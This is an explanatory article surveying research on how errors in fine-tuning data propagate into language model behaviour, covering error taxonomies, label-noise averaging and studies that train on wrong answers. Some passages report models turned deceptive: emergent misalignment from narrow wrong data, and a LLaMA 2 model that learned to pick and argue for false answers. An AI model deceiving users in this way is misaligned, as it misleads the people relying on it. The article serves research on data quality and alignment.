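# When errors in fine-tuning data show up in a language model's behaviour

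## What counts as an error in fine-tuning data, and why its effect is hard to predict

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose. The original training, on a very large body of text, produces a model that can continue almost any passage. Fine-tuning turns it into something more specific, such as a chat assistant or a classifier of medical notes. In instruction tuning, a common form of fine-tuning, each training example pairs an instruction with a desired response, and the examples usually span many tasks. A model trained this way can often follow kinds of instructions that were not in its training data.

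Fine-tuning datasets contain mistakes. Some examples have a wrong answer, some have no answer, and some ask for a summary of an article that isn't included. Such faults are not always rare. Automated checks in *Quality Matters* (Iskander, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) flagged 84.0% and 44.8% of the training examples in two datasets for teaching models to call software tools. A model trained on mistakes sometimes makes the same mistakes. In other cases it correctly answers a question that its training data answered wrongly, and in still others, wrong answers in one field change how it behaves outside that field. Researchers disagree about which of these outcomes to expect, and when.

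### How a model learns from an example

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given an instruction x and the response so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training compares those probabilities with the stored response, whose tokens are y₁ to y_L, and sums up the mismatch in a number called the loss:

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_L₋₁)]

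An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss. Take a yes/no question whose stored answer is "No". If the model already gives "No" a probability of 0.95, the loss on that token is about 0.05 and the weights barely change. If it gives "No" a probability of only 0.05, the loss is about 3. The loss doesn't depend on whether the stored answer is true, so when that answer is wrong and the model was confident of the right one, the loss is large and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the wrong answer more likely.

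Some models are trained with a loss that covers only the response. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) trained the model T0 this way in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, so it learned to produce the target text but not the input. A garbled instruction in such a dataset can still make the model learn the wrong link between question and answer, but the model does not learn to write garbled instructions.

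An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. Over 30 epochs, a model is trained on each wrong answer 30 times, so the number of wrong answers in the dataset understates how often they affect the weights.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the model uses W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices and only they change in training. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have a thickness (the "rank") of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Only experiments can show whether errors affect a model in the same way under both methods, and *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025), a study of models fine-tuned on partly incorrect data, leaves the effect of error levels under methods like LoRA to future work.

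### Trained items and held-out tasks

Researchers can look for the effect of an error in how the fine-tuned model answers the questions in its training data, or in how it handles tasks it never trained on.

Instruction-tuning research mostly measures performance on unseen tasks, because instruction tuning is meant to help models handle them. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) assembled 1,616 tasks, each with a written instruction and a set of inputs with acceptable outputs. For English, they trained on 757 tasks and tested on 119 others, excluding from training any task that shared a source dataset with a test task. Their main score is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears, in the same order, in the model's answer. It is crude, but it works across tasks as different as classification and rewriting.

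A held-out score can reveal that errors have damaged a model's general competence, but it hardly reflects an error that the model repeats only on the task where it learned it. Testing the model on its training examples is better at detecting such errors and worse at measuring general competence. The results can also mislead, because models fail to learn many of their training examples even when the data is correct. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, turned the training examples of ten datasets into multiple-choice questions and tested the models on them after training had converged. On average, 15.3% of the examples remained unlearned, meaning that the model picked the stored answer in fewer than a fifth of repeated attempts. So if a model does not repeat a wrong answer from its data, something may have overridden the error, or the model may never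 have learned that example.

### Six types of error

What counts as an error is unsettled. There is no agreed definition of data quality for language models, as Wu (2026) notes in the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs*, though nearly all studies take it to mean correctness or cleanness. Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023) made the most careful attempt to classify errors in instruction-tuning data. In *DONKII*, they examined three public datasets and described six types of error. The examples below all come from those datasets.

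| Type | Instruction and input | Stored output |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect output | A passage explains how twins can have two different fathers; the question asks whether a woman can produce such twins | "No" |
| Factual or arithmetical error | Calculate the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 | 6.4 (the mean is 6.8) |
| Noise | Write an essay on the benefits of public transportation; the input field holds the stray words "No input required." | An ordinary essay |
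| Underspecified input | Write a tweet summarising an article about an animal rescue in Thailand; the input is just the words "The article" | A tweet celebrating the rescue of 63 bears |
| Model-modality mismatch | Say how a photo could serve a marketing campaign; the input is a placeholder where an image should be | Advice about the missing photo |
| Formatting | Name an event in a short story that causes or enables another | "I decide togotothe tidepool", followed by more words run together |

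The essay itself is good, and the stray words in front of it probably do little harm. The tweet about the bears is fluent and on topic, but it trains the model to invent facts when the source is missing. An example is erroneous if its input, instruction or output is wrong by the standard of its task. This definition doesn't settle whether the example can teach the model anything bad.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues found the errors by a different route in each dataset.

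- The Public Pool of Prompts (P3), the collection behind T0, was too large to check by hand. They trained a model on it, ranked the tasks by how improbable the model found the stored outputs, and inspected the 20 worst. There they found empty outputs, incorrect outputs, and prompts that preprocessing had cut short. They repaired these and then planted artificial errors of similar kinds, so as to know exactly where the errors were.
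- For Super-NaturalInstructions they used the project's own revision history. Of 1,613 tasks, 455 had at least one output that changed between the first uploaded version and the current one. Three annotators compared the versions and agreed on 17 tasks in which at least 90% of the changed examples had contained an error.
- Alpaca is a set of 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, and volunteers had already published a partly corrected version. Three of the study's authors compared 300 examples absent from the corrected version with similar examples from it, and agreed on 146 that contained an error.

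The mix of error types depends heavily on where the data came from. Of the 146 Alpaca errors, 77 were noise and only 13 were incorrect outputs in the narrow sense. In the 17 faulty Super-NaturalInstructions tasks, 516 of the 585 wrong examples were incorrect outputs, and the other 69 were formatting, noise and modality errors.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues do not present the six types as exhaustive, and they left out toxicity and safety. Even their expert annotators missed crucial details, changed their minds in discussion and sometimes disagreed substantially. Under the guidelines, annotators had to be lenient and call two versions equal when in doubt, so the counts lean towards clear-cut cases. Slides on *Donkii* place error and plausible disagreement between human labellers on a continuum. One of the study's examples of a wrong output falls somewhere in the middle, because a reader could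 defend it. The output labels an author's sentiment towards a woman as "Neutral", and the text describes her, without comment, as having chronic depression.

### Two observations that point in opposite directions

The same study includes a small experiment on how errors affect a trained model, and its two parts are a good introduction to the problem.

For the first half, Weber-Genzel and colleagues combined the 17 faulty tasks, uncorrected, with 100 other tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions. The resulting 117 tasks contained 6,985 examples, about 8% of them erroneous. They trained a version of T5, a Google language model, with 3 billion parameters on this data for 30 epochs, following the recipe Wang and colleagues had used for their model Tk-Instruct. They trained a second copy on the same data with every erroneous example replaced by a corrected one from the same task. On held-out tasks,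 the model trained with errors scored 35.7 on ROUGE-L and the model trained on corrected data scored 35.9. The model trained with errors also gave correct answers to items that had wrong answers in its training data. Weber-Genzel and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models may be robust to small numbers of errors.

For the second half, they used the published 3-billion-parameter version of T0 without training it further. They prompted it with a template, which is a fixed wording with slots for the content. This template presents two questions and asks whether they have the same meaning, yes or no. Because of some fault in how T0's data was prepared, every training example that used the template had an empty string as its output, and T0 returned an empty string every time.

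The template belongs to a dataset of question pairs from the website Quora. Sanh and colleagues list six templates for the dataset and give "No" and "Yes" as the intended answers for this one. Their appendix marks the dataset as used in evaluation, in which case the template could not have affected T0's training. But the model card from BigScience, the research collaboration that released T0, lists the dataset among the training data, including that of the 3-billion-parameter version. Weber-Genzel and colleagues report the fault for one template only. If the other five were sound, T0 also trained on many correct examples of the same task, worded differently, and these did not prevent the problem.

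Model size cannot explain the contrast, since both models began as 3-billion-parameter versions of T5. Almost everything else differs, but the most obvious explanation, that 8% is a small proportion, is weaker than it seems.

The 8% is the share of all training examples in the dataset that are erroneous. The share within the faulty tasks is far higher, and although Weber-Genzel and colleagues do not report it, their counts allow an estimate. They list 585 wrong examples over 17 tasks, and no task contributed more than 64 examples, so on average at least 54% of the examples in a faulty task were wrong (585 out of at most 1,088). Their criterion let up to a tenth of the changed examples be sound, which could lower the figure to about 48%.

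The errors were also spread very unevenly across tasks, which the average does not show. Weber-Genzel and colleagues give a chance-level score for each error type, which depends on the proportion of wrong examples to clean ones, so the scores give a rough estimate of the distribution. One task seems to have had formatting errors in all 64 of its examples. Thirteen tasks had 516 incorrect outputs in total, among at most 832 examples, and the remaining three tasks had five errors between them. The task with 64 formatting errors would be the closest counterpart to T0's broken template, because in both cases the model had no clean example of the task to learn from. Weber-Genzel and colleagues do not report how the model behaved on that task.

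So the first half of the experiment supports less than its headline suggests. The scores of 35.7 and 35.9 come from other tasks. A model could have repeated all 585 errors on the tasks they came from and still scored about the same elsewhere, because it had 100 other tasks to learn instruction-following from. Each model has only one score, and without repeated runs we can't tell how much of the 0.2-point gap is chance. The remark about corrected items would be stronger evidence, but it comes without a count. Some of the faulty tasks had flipped yes/no labels, and a model that had learned nothing would answer a yes/no question correctly half the time. Weber-Genzel and colleagues first presented the experiment as a case study in the main text, but in the later version they moved it to an appendix and called it preliminary, which seems right.

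The T0 observation is narrower but better supported. It too lacks a count of the prompts tried, and nobody trained a comparison model with the template repaired. But it is hard to think of another reason why a model would give an empty answer every time a yes/no question used the exact wording that its training data had paired with empty answers. The observation shows that an error in fine-tuning data can pass into a published model intact. It doesn't show how much rarer or less consistent the error would have had to be for T0 to answer "Yes" or "No".

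That second matter is the error count, the absolute number of erroneous examples rather than their share. The Tk-Instruct experiment had 585 erroneous examples and roughly 200 weight updates for the model to learn them. T0 was trained for 12,200 updates, and the Quora dataset holds several hundred thousand question pairs, so the empty answers may have outnumbered the 585 errors many times over.

### Three outcomes and four views

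A reproduced error is an error in the data that the trained model makes again on the same or similar inputs, such as T0's empty string. A corrected error is one that the model does not make, because other examples or its earlier training outweigh it. The Tk-Instruct items that the model answered correctly despite wrong training answers may be examples, subject to the doubts above. A spreading error changes the model's behaviour on inputs unlike those it trained on. The held-out score in the Tk-Instruct experiment is a partial test for spreading, since it would detect a general loss of competence but not whether the model had become more likely to deceive or give dangerous advice.

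One dataset can produce all three outcomes at once, and the main views in the literature differ over which to expect.

The most reassuring view is that errors average out if they differ from example to example and follow no rule. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), for instance, reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 66.8 on a reasoning benchmark after training on clean instructions and 67.4 after training with 75% perturbation, though the noise was in the instructions.

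The opposing view is that models copy what they are shown, so every increase in the share of errors does some harm. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* found that modest amounts of incorrect data sharply reduced competence, and it rejects the idea that some incorrect data is acceptable.

A third group of researchers emphasizes the form of the error. They expect a model to learn errors that consistently follow one rule, especially when a cue in the prompt, such as a template or a name, distinguishes them from the other examples. The type of error also matters. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared three kinds of noise and found that wrong labels did the most damage, while typing and grammar errors occasionally helped a little.

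The last view is that training on wrong answers in a narrow field can make a model broadly harmful or deceptive, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Its supporters can point to *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, which reports a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned outputs when only 10% to 25% of the data is wrong.

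## The view that scattered errors average out

The main argument for tolerating errors in fine-tuning data is that wrong answers to a question often differ from one another. When they do, the right answer can still be the most common one in the dataset, and a model that learns the most common answer will be right. The nearly equal scores of the two Tk-Instruct models are consistent with this argument.

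### Why the right answer can stay on top

Suppose that many training examples ask the same question, or questions so similar that the model treats them alike. Let q(y) be the fraction of these examples whose stored answer is y, and let p(y) be the probability that the model gives to y. The average loss per example is then

average loss = −Σ q(y) log p(y)

with the sum running over all possible answers. This quantity is smallest when p(y) equals q(y) for every answer. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in the data, whatever the truth is.

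Now let K be the number of possible answers and e the error share within this task, and spread the errors evenly over the K − 1 wrong answers. The model with the lowest loss gives the right answer a probability of 1 − e and each wrong answer e/(K − 1). The right answer is the most likely one as long as

1 − e > e/(K − 1), which rearranges to e < (K − 1)/K

The limit is 50% for a yes/no question, 90% for a question with ten possible answers, and 99.9% for a sum with a thousand possible results.

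If a question has ten possible answers and 60% of the training examples are wrong, with the errors spread evenly, a model that matches the data gives the right answer a probability of 40% and each of the nine wrong answers about 6.7%. The right answer is then six times as likely as any single wrong answer, and the model's average loss is about 1.99. A model that gave the right answer 91% and each wrong answer 1% would have an average loss of about 2.80 on the same data, so training would lower its probability of answering correctly towards 40%.

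If all the errors fall on one wrong answer, that answer wins by 60% to 40%. The other eight wrong answers are unused, so the limit on the error share drops from 90% to 50%. If the same errors are split evenly between two wrong answers, each has 30% and the right answer wins again. The outcome depends on how the errors are spread as well as their share, because the right answer wins only when it is more common than the most common wrong answer.

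### The best answer and a random answer

How often a model with these probabilities is wrong depends on how its users draw answers from it. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely answer, so in the 60% example it is right every time. Random sampling draws each answer in proportion to its probability, so it is wrong 60% of the time.

A setting called temperature covers the range in between. At temperature τ, the software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities, the right answer in the example rises from 40% to 80%. At 0.25 it reaches about 99%. A low temperature makes the errors rarer in the output but leaves them in the model's probabilities.

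Longer responses are more complicated because greedy decoding chooses one token at a time, and the right token has to be the most probable at every step. If most of the wrong responses open with the same phrase before diverging, the model will start with that phrase instead of the right one.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model can outperform everyone who produced its training data. They proved that ordinary sampling can't achieve this in their setting, because the model reproduces an average of its sources, which is never better than the best source. At a low temperature, the model in effect takes a majority vote among the sources, which can outperform every one of them. They tested this by training 50-million-parameter models on records of human chess games. A model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 played at about 1500 when the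 temperature was close to zero.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data was not varied enough, and they found less variety in the stronger group's moves in common positions. A player rated 1000 may be much like a stronger player who blunders at random, but players rated 1500 may share the same misunderstandings, and a vote does not remove a mistake that most voters make. According to *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), low-temperature sampling removes errors as long as the sources' errors are uncorrelated.

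### A direct test on contradictory answers

Chess games contain no labelled errors, so they test the derivation only loosely. For a tighter test, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on mathematical problems, with half of the solutions right and half wrong. He varied the number of wrong rules that produced the errors and measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the right solution than to one particular wrong solution.

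With a single wrong rule, the right solution won 47% of these comparisons, roughly a tie. It won 79% with two wrong rules and 90% with ten. But its share of the total probability, measured against all the wrong solutions together, was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten, so the models had not become better at distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones. Instead, the probability of a wrong solution was split among more alternatives, as the derivation predicts. In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov interpreted the jump from 47% to 79% as evidence of something deeper, but withdrew that interpretation after measuring the total.

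He did find a modest preference for the truth beyond this splitting. In another dataset, each problem appeared twice, once solved correctly and once with a random error, so a model that merely matched frequencies would give the correct solution half the probability. A model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0%. Smaller models showed no such preference on that data. Models of up to about 3 billion parameters, trained on a larger dataset of the same kind, gave the correct solution about 55% to 57%. With greedy decoding, the 86-million-parameter model solved 52.8% of problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on errors that followed one consistent rule.

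### The history in image classifiers

The best-known evidence for this view predates instruction tuning. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For every correctly labelled image, they added up to 100 images with labels drawn at random. A random label is right one time in ten, so at the highest setting 11 of every 101 labels were correct and about 89% were wrong, close to the 90% expected if every label were random. Their best network still recognised 91% of the test digits.

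They also tried uneven errors, with 20 randomly labelled images for each clean one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread errors until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one, and then it collapsed. This matches the limit from the derivation. They attribute the robustness to the way networks learn from batches, groups of examples that jointly determine one update to the weights. Within a batch, randomly labelled examples push the weights in conflicting directions and roughly cancel out, while the correct examples push the same way and add up. Larger batches made the networks more robust, as one would expect if cancellation is the cause.

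Two features of the experiment limit how widely its result applies. Rolnick and colleagues added wrong labels to a fixed number of correct ones, whereas in most real datasets a wrong answer replaces a right one. The network also needed many correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, about 2,000 when there were 10 noisy labels for each clean one and about 10,000 when there were 50. For the same amount of data, clean labels always gave better results than noisy ones.

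The argument also has a gap that these figures don't show. The derivation pools many examples of the same question, but in a typical fine-tuning dataset each question appears once, with one stored answer. If the model can tell every example apart, then for each question q(y) is 1 for the stored answer and 0 for everything else. The loss is smallest when the model assigns probability 1 to every stored answer, including the wrong ones. The errors don't average out because the model has not combined any examples. The argument therefore works only if the model learns something its examples have in common instead of memorising them one by one.

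Networks can both learn the patterns in their data and memorise the errors. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) concluded that networks learn simple, shared patterns first and memorise the exceptions later. They replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in two image datasets with random ones and followed the networks through training. Accuracy on fresh, correctly labelled images peaked before the networks had fitted their training labels, then fell as they went on to fit the random ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, slowed the memorising without much harm to what the networks learned from real data.

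This could explain why scattered errors would average out in fine-tuning, where training is often short. It also implies that they may stop averaging out if training goes on too long, since a model that sees the same wrong examples over many epochs may memorise them.

### Costs below the limit

The derivation describes an ideal model, which has unlimited data and fits it perfectly. An experiment by Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, shows how far a real fine-tuned model departs from that ideal. They fine-tuned a model with about 395 million parameters that reads a message and picks one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a complaint. The model assigns a probability to each option and writes no text. After training on 2,818 examples, it chose correctly on 86.9% of new items. Khan and Misri then replaced some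 of the training labels with wrong ones.

| Wrong training labels | How the errors fall | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Evenly over the other options | −0.2 |
| 20% | Evenly over the other options | −3.4 |
| 40% | Evenly over the other options | −8.7 |
| 20% | All on one easily confused option | −7.4 |

The right answer was still the most common one in all of these runs, so the derivation would predict no loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell anyway, probably because some options had only a few dozen examples, so few that chance has a large effect. Each noisy figure comes from a single run, and the drop of 0.2 points is too small to distinguish from zero. The larger drops are harder to attribute to chance, and together they suggest that scattered errors do little harm at low shares but reduce accuracy at 20%.

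The last row matters more for the averaging view, because the same number of errors did about twice the damage when the errors were consistent. Khan and Misri did not test consistent errors that used an arbitrary wrong option instead of an easily confused one, so the consistency and the choice of an easily confused option may both have contributed.

Real errors also tend to favour the same wrong answers. Khan and Misri had a second language model label their test items independently. Its label differed from the stored answer on 33 items, and on 16 of those it chose the option that their trained models most often confused with the stored answer. Errors in longer responses follow some patterns too. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) examines 601 model solutions with wrong final answers, 93.5% of which fit one or more of six common error types. This is weaker evidence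 of agreement, because two errors of the same type, such as arithmetic slips, can lead to different wrong answers. But it still suggests that evenly spread errors are the best case rather than the typical one.

### Self-Instruct

*Self-Instruct* (2022) did the most to show that language models can benefit from faulty instruction data. Wang, Kordi and colleagues wanted to produce instruction data without paying people to write it. Starting from 175 handwritten tasks, they prompted GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, to invent new instructions, inputs and outputs. After filtering, they had about 52,000 instructions with 82,000 examples.

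One of the authors audited a random sample of 200 examples. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of them and the input was appropriate in 79%, but the output was correct and acceptable in only 58%. In total, 46% of the examples had a fault in at least one part.

They fine-tuned GPT-3 on it anyway, for two epochs. GPT-3's ROUGE-L score on the 119 held-out tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions rose from 6.8 to 39.9. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. GPT-3 fine-tuned on a similar amount of T0's training data scored 37.9.

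The gain is real, but it is weak evidence of how much harm the errors did. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop at the right point. An example with a wrong answer can still teach a model to address the instruction, use the expected format and stop. Wang, Kordi and colleagues point out that most of the faulty outputs were in the right format or partly correct. The wrong answers also came from GPT-3 itself, and training on mistakes a model already tends to make probably changes it less than training on mistakes it rarely makes.

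A comparison with cleaner data is a better measure of the harm from errors, and *Self-Instruct* reports one. A later and stronger version of InstructGPT wrote new outputs for the same instructions and inputs, and GPT-3 was then fine-tuned again on the new data. In human ratings on 252 new instructions, the resulting model did 10% better than the one trained on the original outputs. The new outputs may have been better written as well as more often correct, so errors need not account for the whole difference. A model can gain a great deal from data that is half faulty and still gain more from better data. People who cite *Self-Instruct* as proof that errors don't matter leave out the gain from better data.

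### Reasoning that ends in a wrong answer

A more surprising result concerns reasoning traces, which are solutions written out step by step. Developers usually discard traces whose final answers are wrong, but Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, trained models only on these traces.

They had Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, attempt each training problem 64 times, then built one dataset from traces with correct final answers and another from traces with wrong ones. Human solutions, where they existed, formed a third dataset. They fine-tuned smaller models on each dataset separately and tested them on new problems, grading only the final answer or, for programs, whether the code passed its tests. The results for the smallest Gemma model, with 2 billion parameters, were as follows.

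| Test | Not fine-tuned, four worked examples in the prompt | Human solutions | Traces with wrong answers | Traces with right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 17% | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 25% | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| Countdown (reach a target number) | 6% | none available | 16% | 36% |
| MBPP (short programs) | not reported | 22% | 26% | 29% |

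Training on traces with wrong answers led to higher scores than training on human solutions on all three tests that allow the comparison. These are the best scores reached at any point in training, which inflates the results for all the models, but on MATH the order stayed the same when Chandra and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds (16.2%, 18.3% and 22.3% on average). A Qwen model that could already solve 53% of the MATH problems gained nothing from the wrong-answer traces.

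Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that text written by a related model is closer to what the student model would write itself, and so easier to learn from. At the start of training, the small Gemma model's loss was 0.86 on human solutions and 0.58 on the wrong-answer traces. When they had the large Gemma model reword the human solutions without changing the reasoning, the small model's MATH score rose from 17% to 20%, and a 9-billion-parameter version's score rose from 30% to 37%. However, the rewording may have changed more than the style. In the example they print, it also adds a closing line, absent from the human solution, in the format specified in the test prompt.

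Their other explanation is that a trace with a wrong answer contains many valid steps. In their example, the problem asks how many ways a student can choose four of six courses, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. The wrong-answer trace splits the problem into the correct three cases but miscounts two of them and arrives at 15. A trace with the right answer, 9, counts the same case three times and reaches it by luck. Chandra and colleagues checked ten traces of each kind from the large Gemma model. Six of the ten with wrong answers had only minor problems, and four of the ten with right answers had seriously flawed reasoning. They suggest that their findings may also help explain reports of models improving when trained with incorrect rewards.

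This second explanation is also the main objection to using the result to support the averaging view. The loss adds up over every token, so a trace of several hundred tokens with one miscalculation trains the model mostly on correct text. Every final answer in the dataset is wrong, but the share of wrong steps may be quite low. If so, the experiment shows that models learn from mostly correct reasoning, which is much less surprising than learning from errors. In tasks like Countdown, where the final answer depends on getting every step right, models trained on right-answer traces did more than twice as well as those trained on wrong-answer traces.

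The same caution applies to *Hint Tuning* (2026). Training on 1,000 traces, 579 of them with wrong answers, beat training on only the 421 correct ones. The scores were 50.0% against 43.3% on one set of competition problems and 53.3% against 33.3% on another. But removing the wrong answers also shrank the dataset by more than half and removed most of the long attempts at hard problems, so the filtered set was worse in ways unrelated to errors.

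Chandra and colleagues did test the effect of flawed reasoning itself. They asked the large Gemma model for solutions built on invented formulas. In one, the model added a square root and a cube root to a simple proportion about lemons and lemonade, and got 9.26 instead of 3. They mixed these solutions with ones that reached the right answer, in different ratios, and trained the 2-billion-parameter model on each mixture. Its best MATH score was 23% with no flawed solutions, 18% when they made up a quarter of the dataset, 14% at half and 12% at three quarters.

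If the invented formulas had cancelled out, the first quarter should have barely lowered the score, but the score fell by five points. The formulas may not have been well scattered, since they all came from one model following one prompt, and such a model could easily repeat the same kinds of error. The small model scored 8% when trained only on flawed traces, below the 12% it scored with no fine-tuning and no worked examples.

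## The view that models copy the errors they are shown

Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses, making them more likely whether they are true or false. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on longer responses write longer responses. It would be odd if a model copied the length, tone and layout of its examples but not their mistakes. The averaging argument gives one reason this could happen, but only if the model pools many examples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) takes it as established that models replicate errors from their original training data, though it adds that later training removes some of them, such as common misconceptions.

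### Training on a chosen share of false answers

Cho (2024), in *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, built a dataset whose share of errors can be set anywhere from 0% to 100%. It has about 20,000 questions from nine public sources, covering school science, common sense, reasoning and programming. Each question has a correct answer and a false one, both with explanations. For the false answer, Cho picked a wrong option at random and had ChatGPT write an explanation supporting it, then discarded any explanation that mentioned the right answer. Programming questions have no options, so their false answer is the answer to a different question.

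Cho fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA 1 and LLaMA 2 on data with five different shares of errors, for five epochs each, and tested them on 16 benchmarks. These are some of the scores for LLaMA 2, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Not fine-tuned | 0% false | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all benchmarks | 56.2 | 57.0 | 55.8 | 54.1 | 51.1 | 45.7 |
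| MMLU (exam questions with four options) | 55.1 | 57.5 | 54.4 | 52.7 | 49.3 | 19.7 |
| Conceptual combinations (reading comprehension) | 66.0 | 68.9 | 69.9 | 61.2 | 43.7 | 15.5 |
| OpenbookQA (common sense) | 44.2 | 44.2 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 42.2 | 42.2 |
| HellaSwag (likely endings for a passage) | 80.8 | 78.4 | 78.3 | 77.9 | 78.5 | 77.8 |

The average falls at every step, and so does LLaMA 1's, from 54.7% to 48.0%. Cho stresses how closely scores follow the share of errors. GPT-4o also got worse when *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* trained it on data that was 10% to 90% incorrect.

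The MMLU scores follow a different pattern from the average, though. LLaMA 2 lost about 8 points as the error share rose from zero to 75%, and another 30 when it reached 100%, leaving no correct answers. At 75%, the model still got about half the exam questions right, twice what guessing would achieve. That looks more like averaging than copying. Cho chose the wrong options at random, so for questions with four options the limit under the averaging argument is an error share of 75%, and the large drop came only beyond that point.

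LLaMA 2's final MMLU score of 19.7% is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model must have used some knowledge of the right answers to avoid them. After clean training it scored 57.5%, roughly what a model would score if it knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. If that model avoided every right answer it knew and still guessed the rest, it would score about 14%. LLaMA 2's final score is roughly halfway between 14% and 25%. LLaMA 1, the weaker model, scored 26.5%.

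Cho concludes that LLaMA 2 had learned to lie. Asked whom to visit when sick, the model chose an engineer over a doctor and praised engineers' problem-solving skills. Cho places such questions outside the training domain, which seems to overstate how new they were, since the dataset includes common-sense questions and school science. The scores can't show whether the model "intends" anything, but they suggest that it learned a general rule of choosing a wrong option and arguing for it, and applied that rule to new questions. This is imitation of a habit, which doesn't require the model to have retained any of the particular false answers in the data.

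The OpenbookQA scores are also evidence against fact-by-fact copying. Cho's training data includes questions from OpenbookQA, so if the model copied individual errors, its score on this benchmark should have been among those that fell most, but it fell by only two points. The scoring method may partly explain the small drop, because a model can learn to pick the wrong letter from a list without changing which sentence it rates most likely.

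Cho also retrained the fully corrupted LLaMA 2 on clean data. The model recovered much of its performance on most benchmarks but didn't reach the level of a model trained on clean data alone. One would expect a large recovery if the false data had mostly taught a habit and left the underlying knowledge in place.

Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Surface*, ran a related test on existing instruction data. They took 10,000 examples each from Super-NaturalInstructions, from a cleaned version of Alpaca, and from Dolly, another dataset written by people, and corrupted half of each set. A script replaced "True" with "False" and swapped numbers for random ones, while GPT-4 altered longer outputs to make them incorrect. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on the clean and corrupted versions and tested the resulting models on 1,000 examples from another collection of tasks.

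The model trained on corrupted Super-NaturalInstructions data performed worse than the one trained on clean data. The written findings mention a drop for only this one of the three datasets, and the test may not have been sensitive enough to show much. Even the model trained on clean data scored only 0.081 on a ROUGE scale from 0 to 1.

### A lower score is not a copied error

Neither Cho nor Das and colleagues measured copying, because both tested on new questions, for which the model has no stored wrong answer to repeat. A model's score on new questions can fall because it has learned a bad habit, training has disturbed its abilities, or it now words its answers differently from the reference answers.

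A model can also copy errors without any change in its score. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch to add four-digit numbers, using 40,000 examples, 5% of which had wrong sums. For those examples, they tracked how often the model gave the wrong sum from the training data and how often it gave the true one, judging by the first digit. They tracked accuracy on new sums separately.

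By step 4,000 of training, the model gave the true answer for almost all the items with wrong sums, though it had never seen those answers. After step 5,000 it began switching to the wrong answers in its training data. By the end it reproduced nearly all of them and still got nearly all new sums right. Even then, it was still computing some of the true answers to the items with wrong sums. Du and colleagues could read off the true digit for about half of these items partway through the network, and the memorised digit replaced it only in later layers.

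This measures copying directly, but the setup is very different from fine-tuning because the model was trained from scratch on a single narrow task.

The closest equivalent for fine-tuned models is evidence against the copying view. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, then fine-tuned other models on only the 25,778 attempts that ended in a wrong answer. On mathematics benchmarks, these models reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained on the correct attempts, a smaller gap than Chandra and colleagues found. A 4-billion-parameter model also solved 34.6% of the training problems after fine-tuning, up from 13.1% before, although every solution it had trained on was wrong.

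A model that mainly memorised final answers would have got worse. But this model still failed on about 65% of its attempts, and Yu and colleagues don't report how many of those failures ended in a wrong answer from the data. The data also contained eight or nine wrong attempts per problem on average, probably with varying answers, so for many problems there was no single wrong answer to copy.

### The study-abroad adviser

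Hosen (2025), in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, started from false claims in a fine-tuned model's output and looked for their source. The model advises students who want to study abroad. To make its training data, Hosen filled question templates with random values, such as countries and degree levels, and had Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, write the replies. Some of the questions were about things that don't exist, such as a master's degree in data science at Harvard Medical School, and Gemini answered them anyway. Hosen's scripts checked the data for structure and duplicates but not for factual accuracy.

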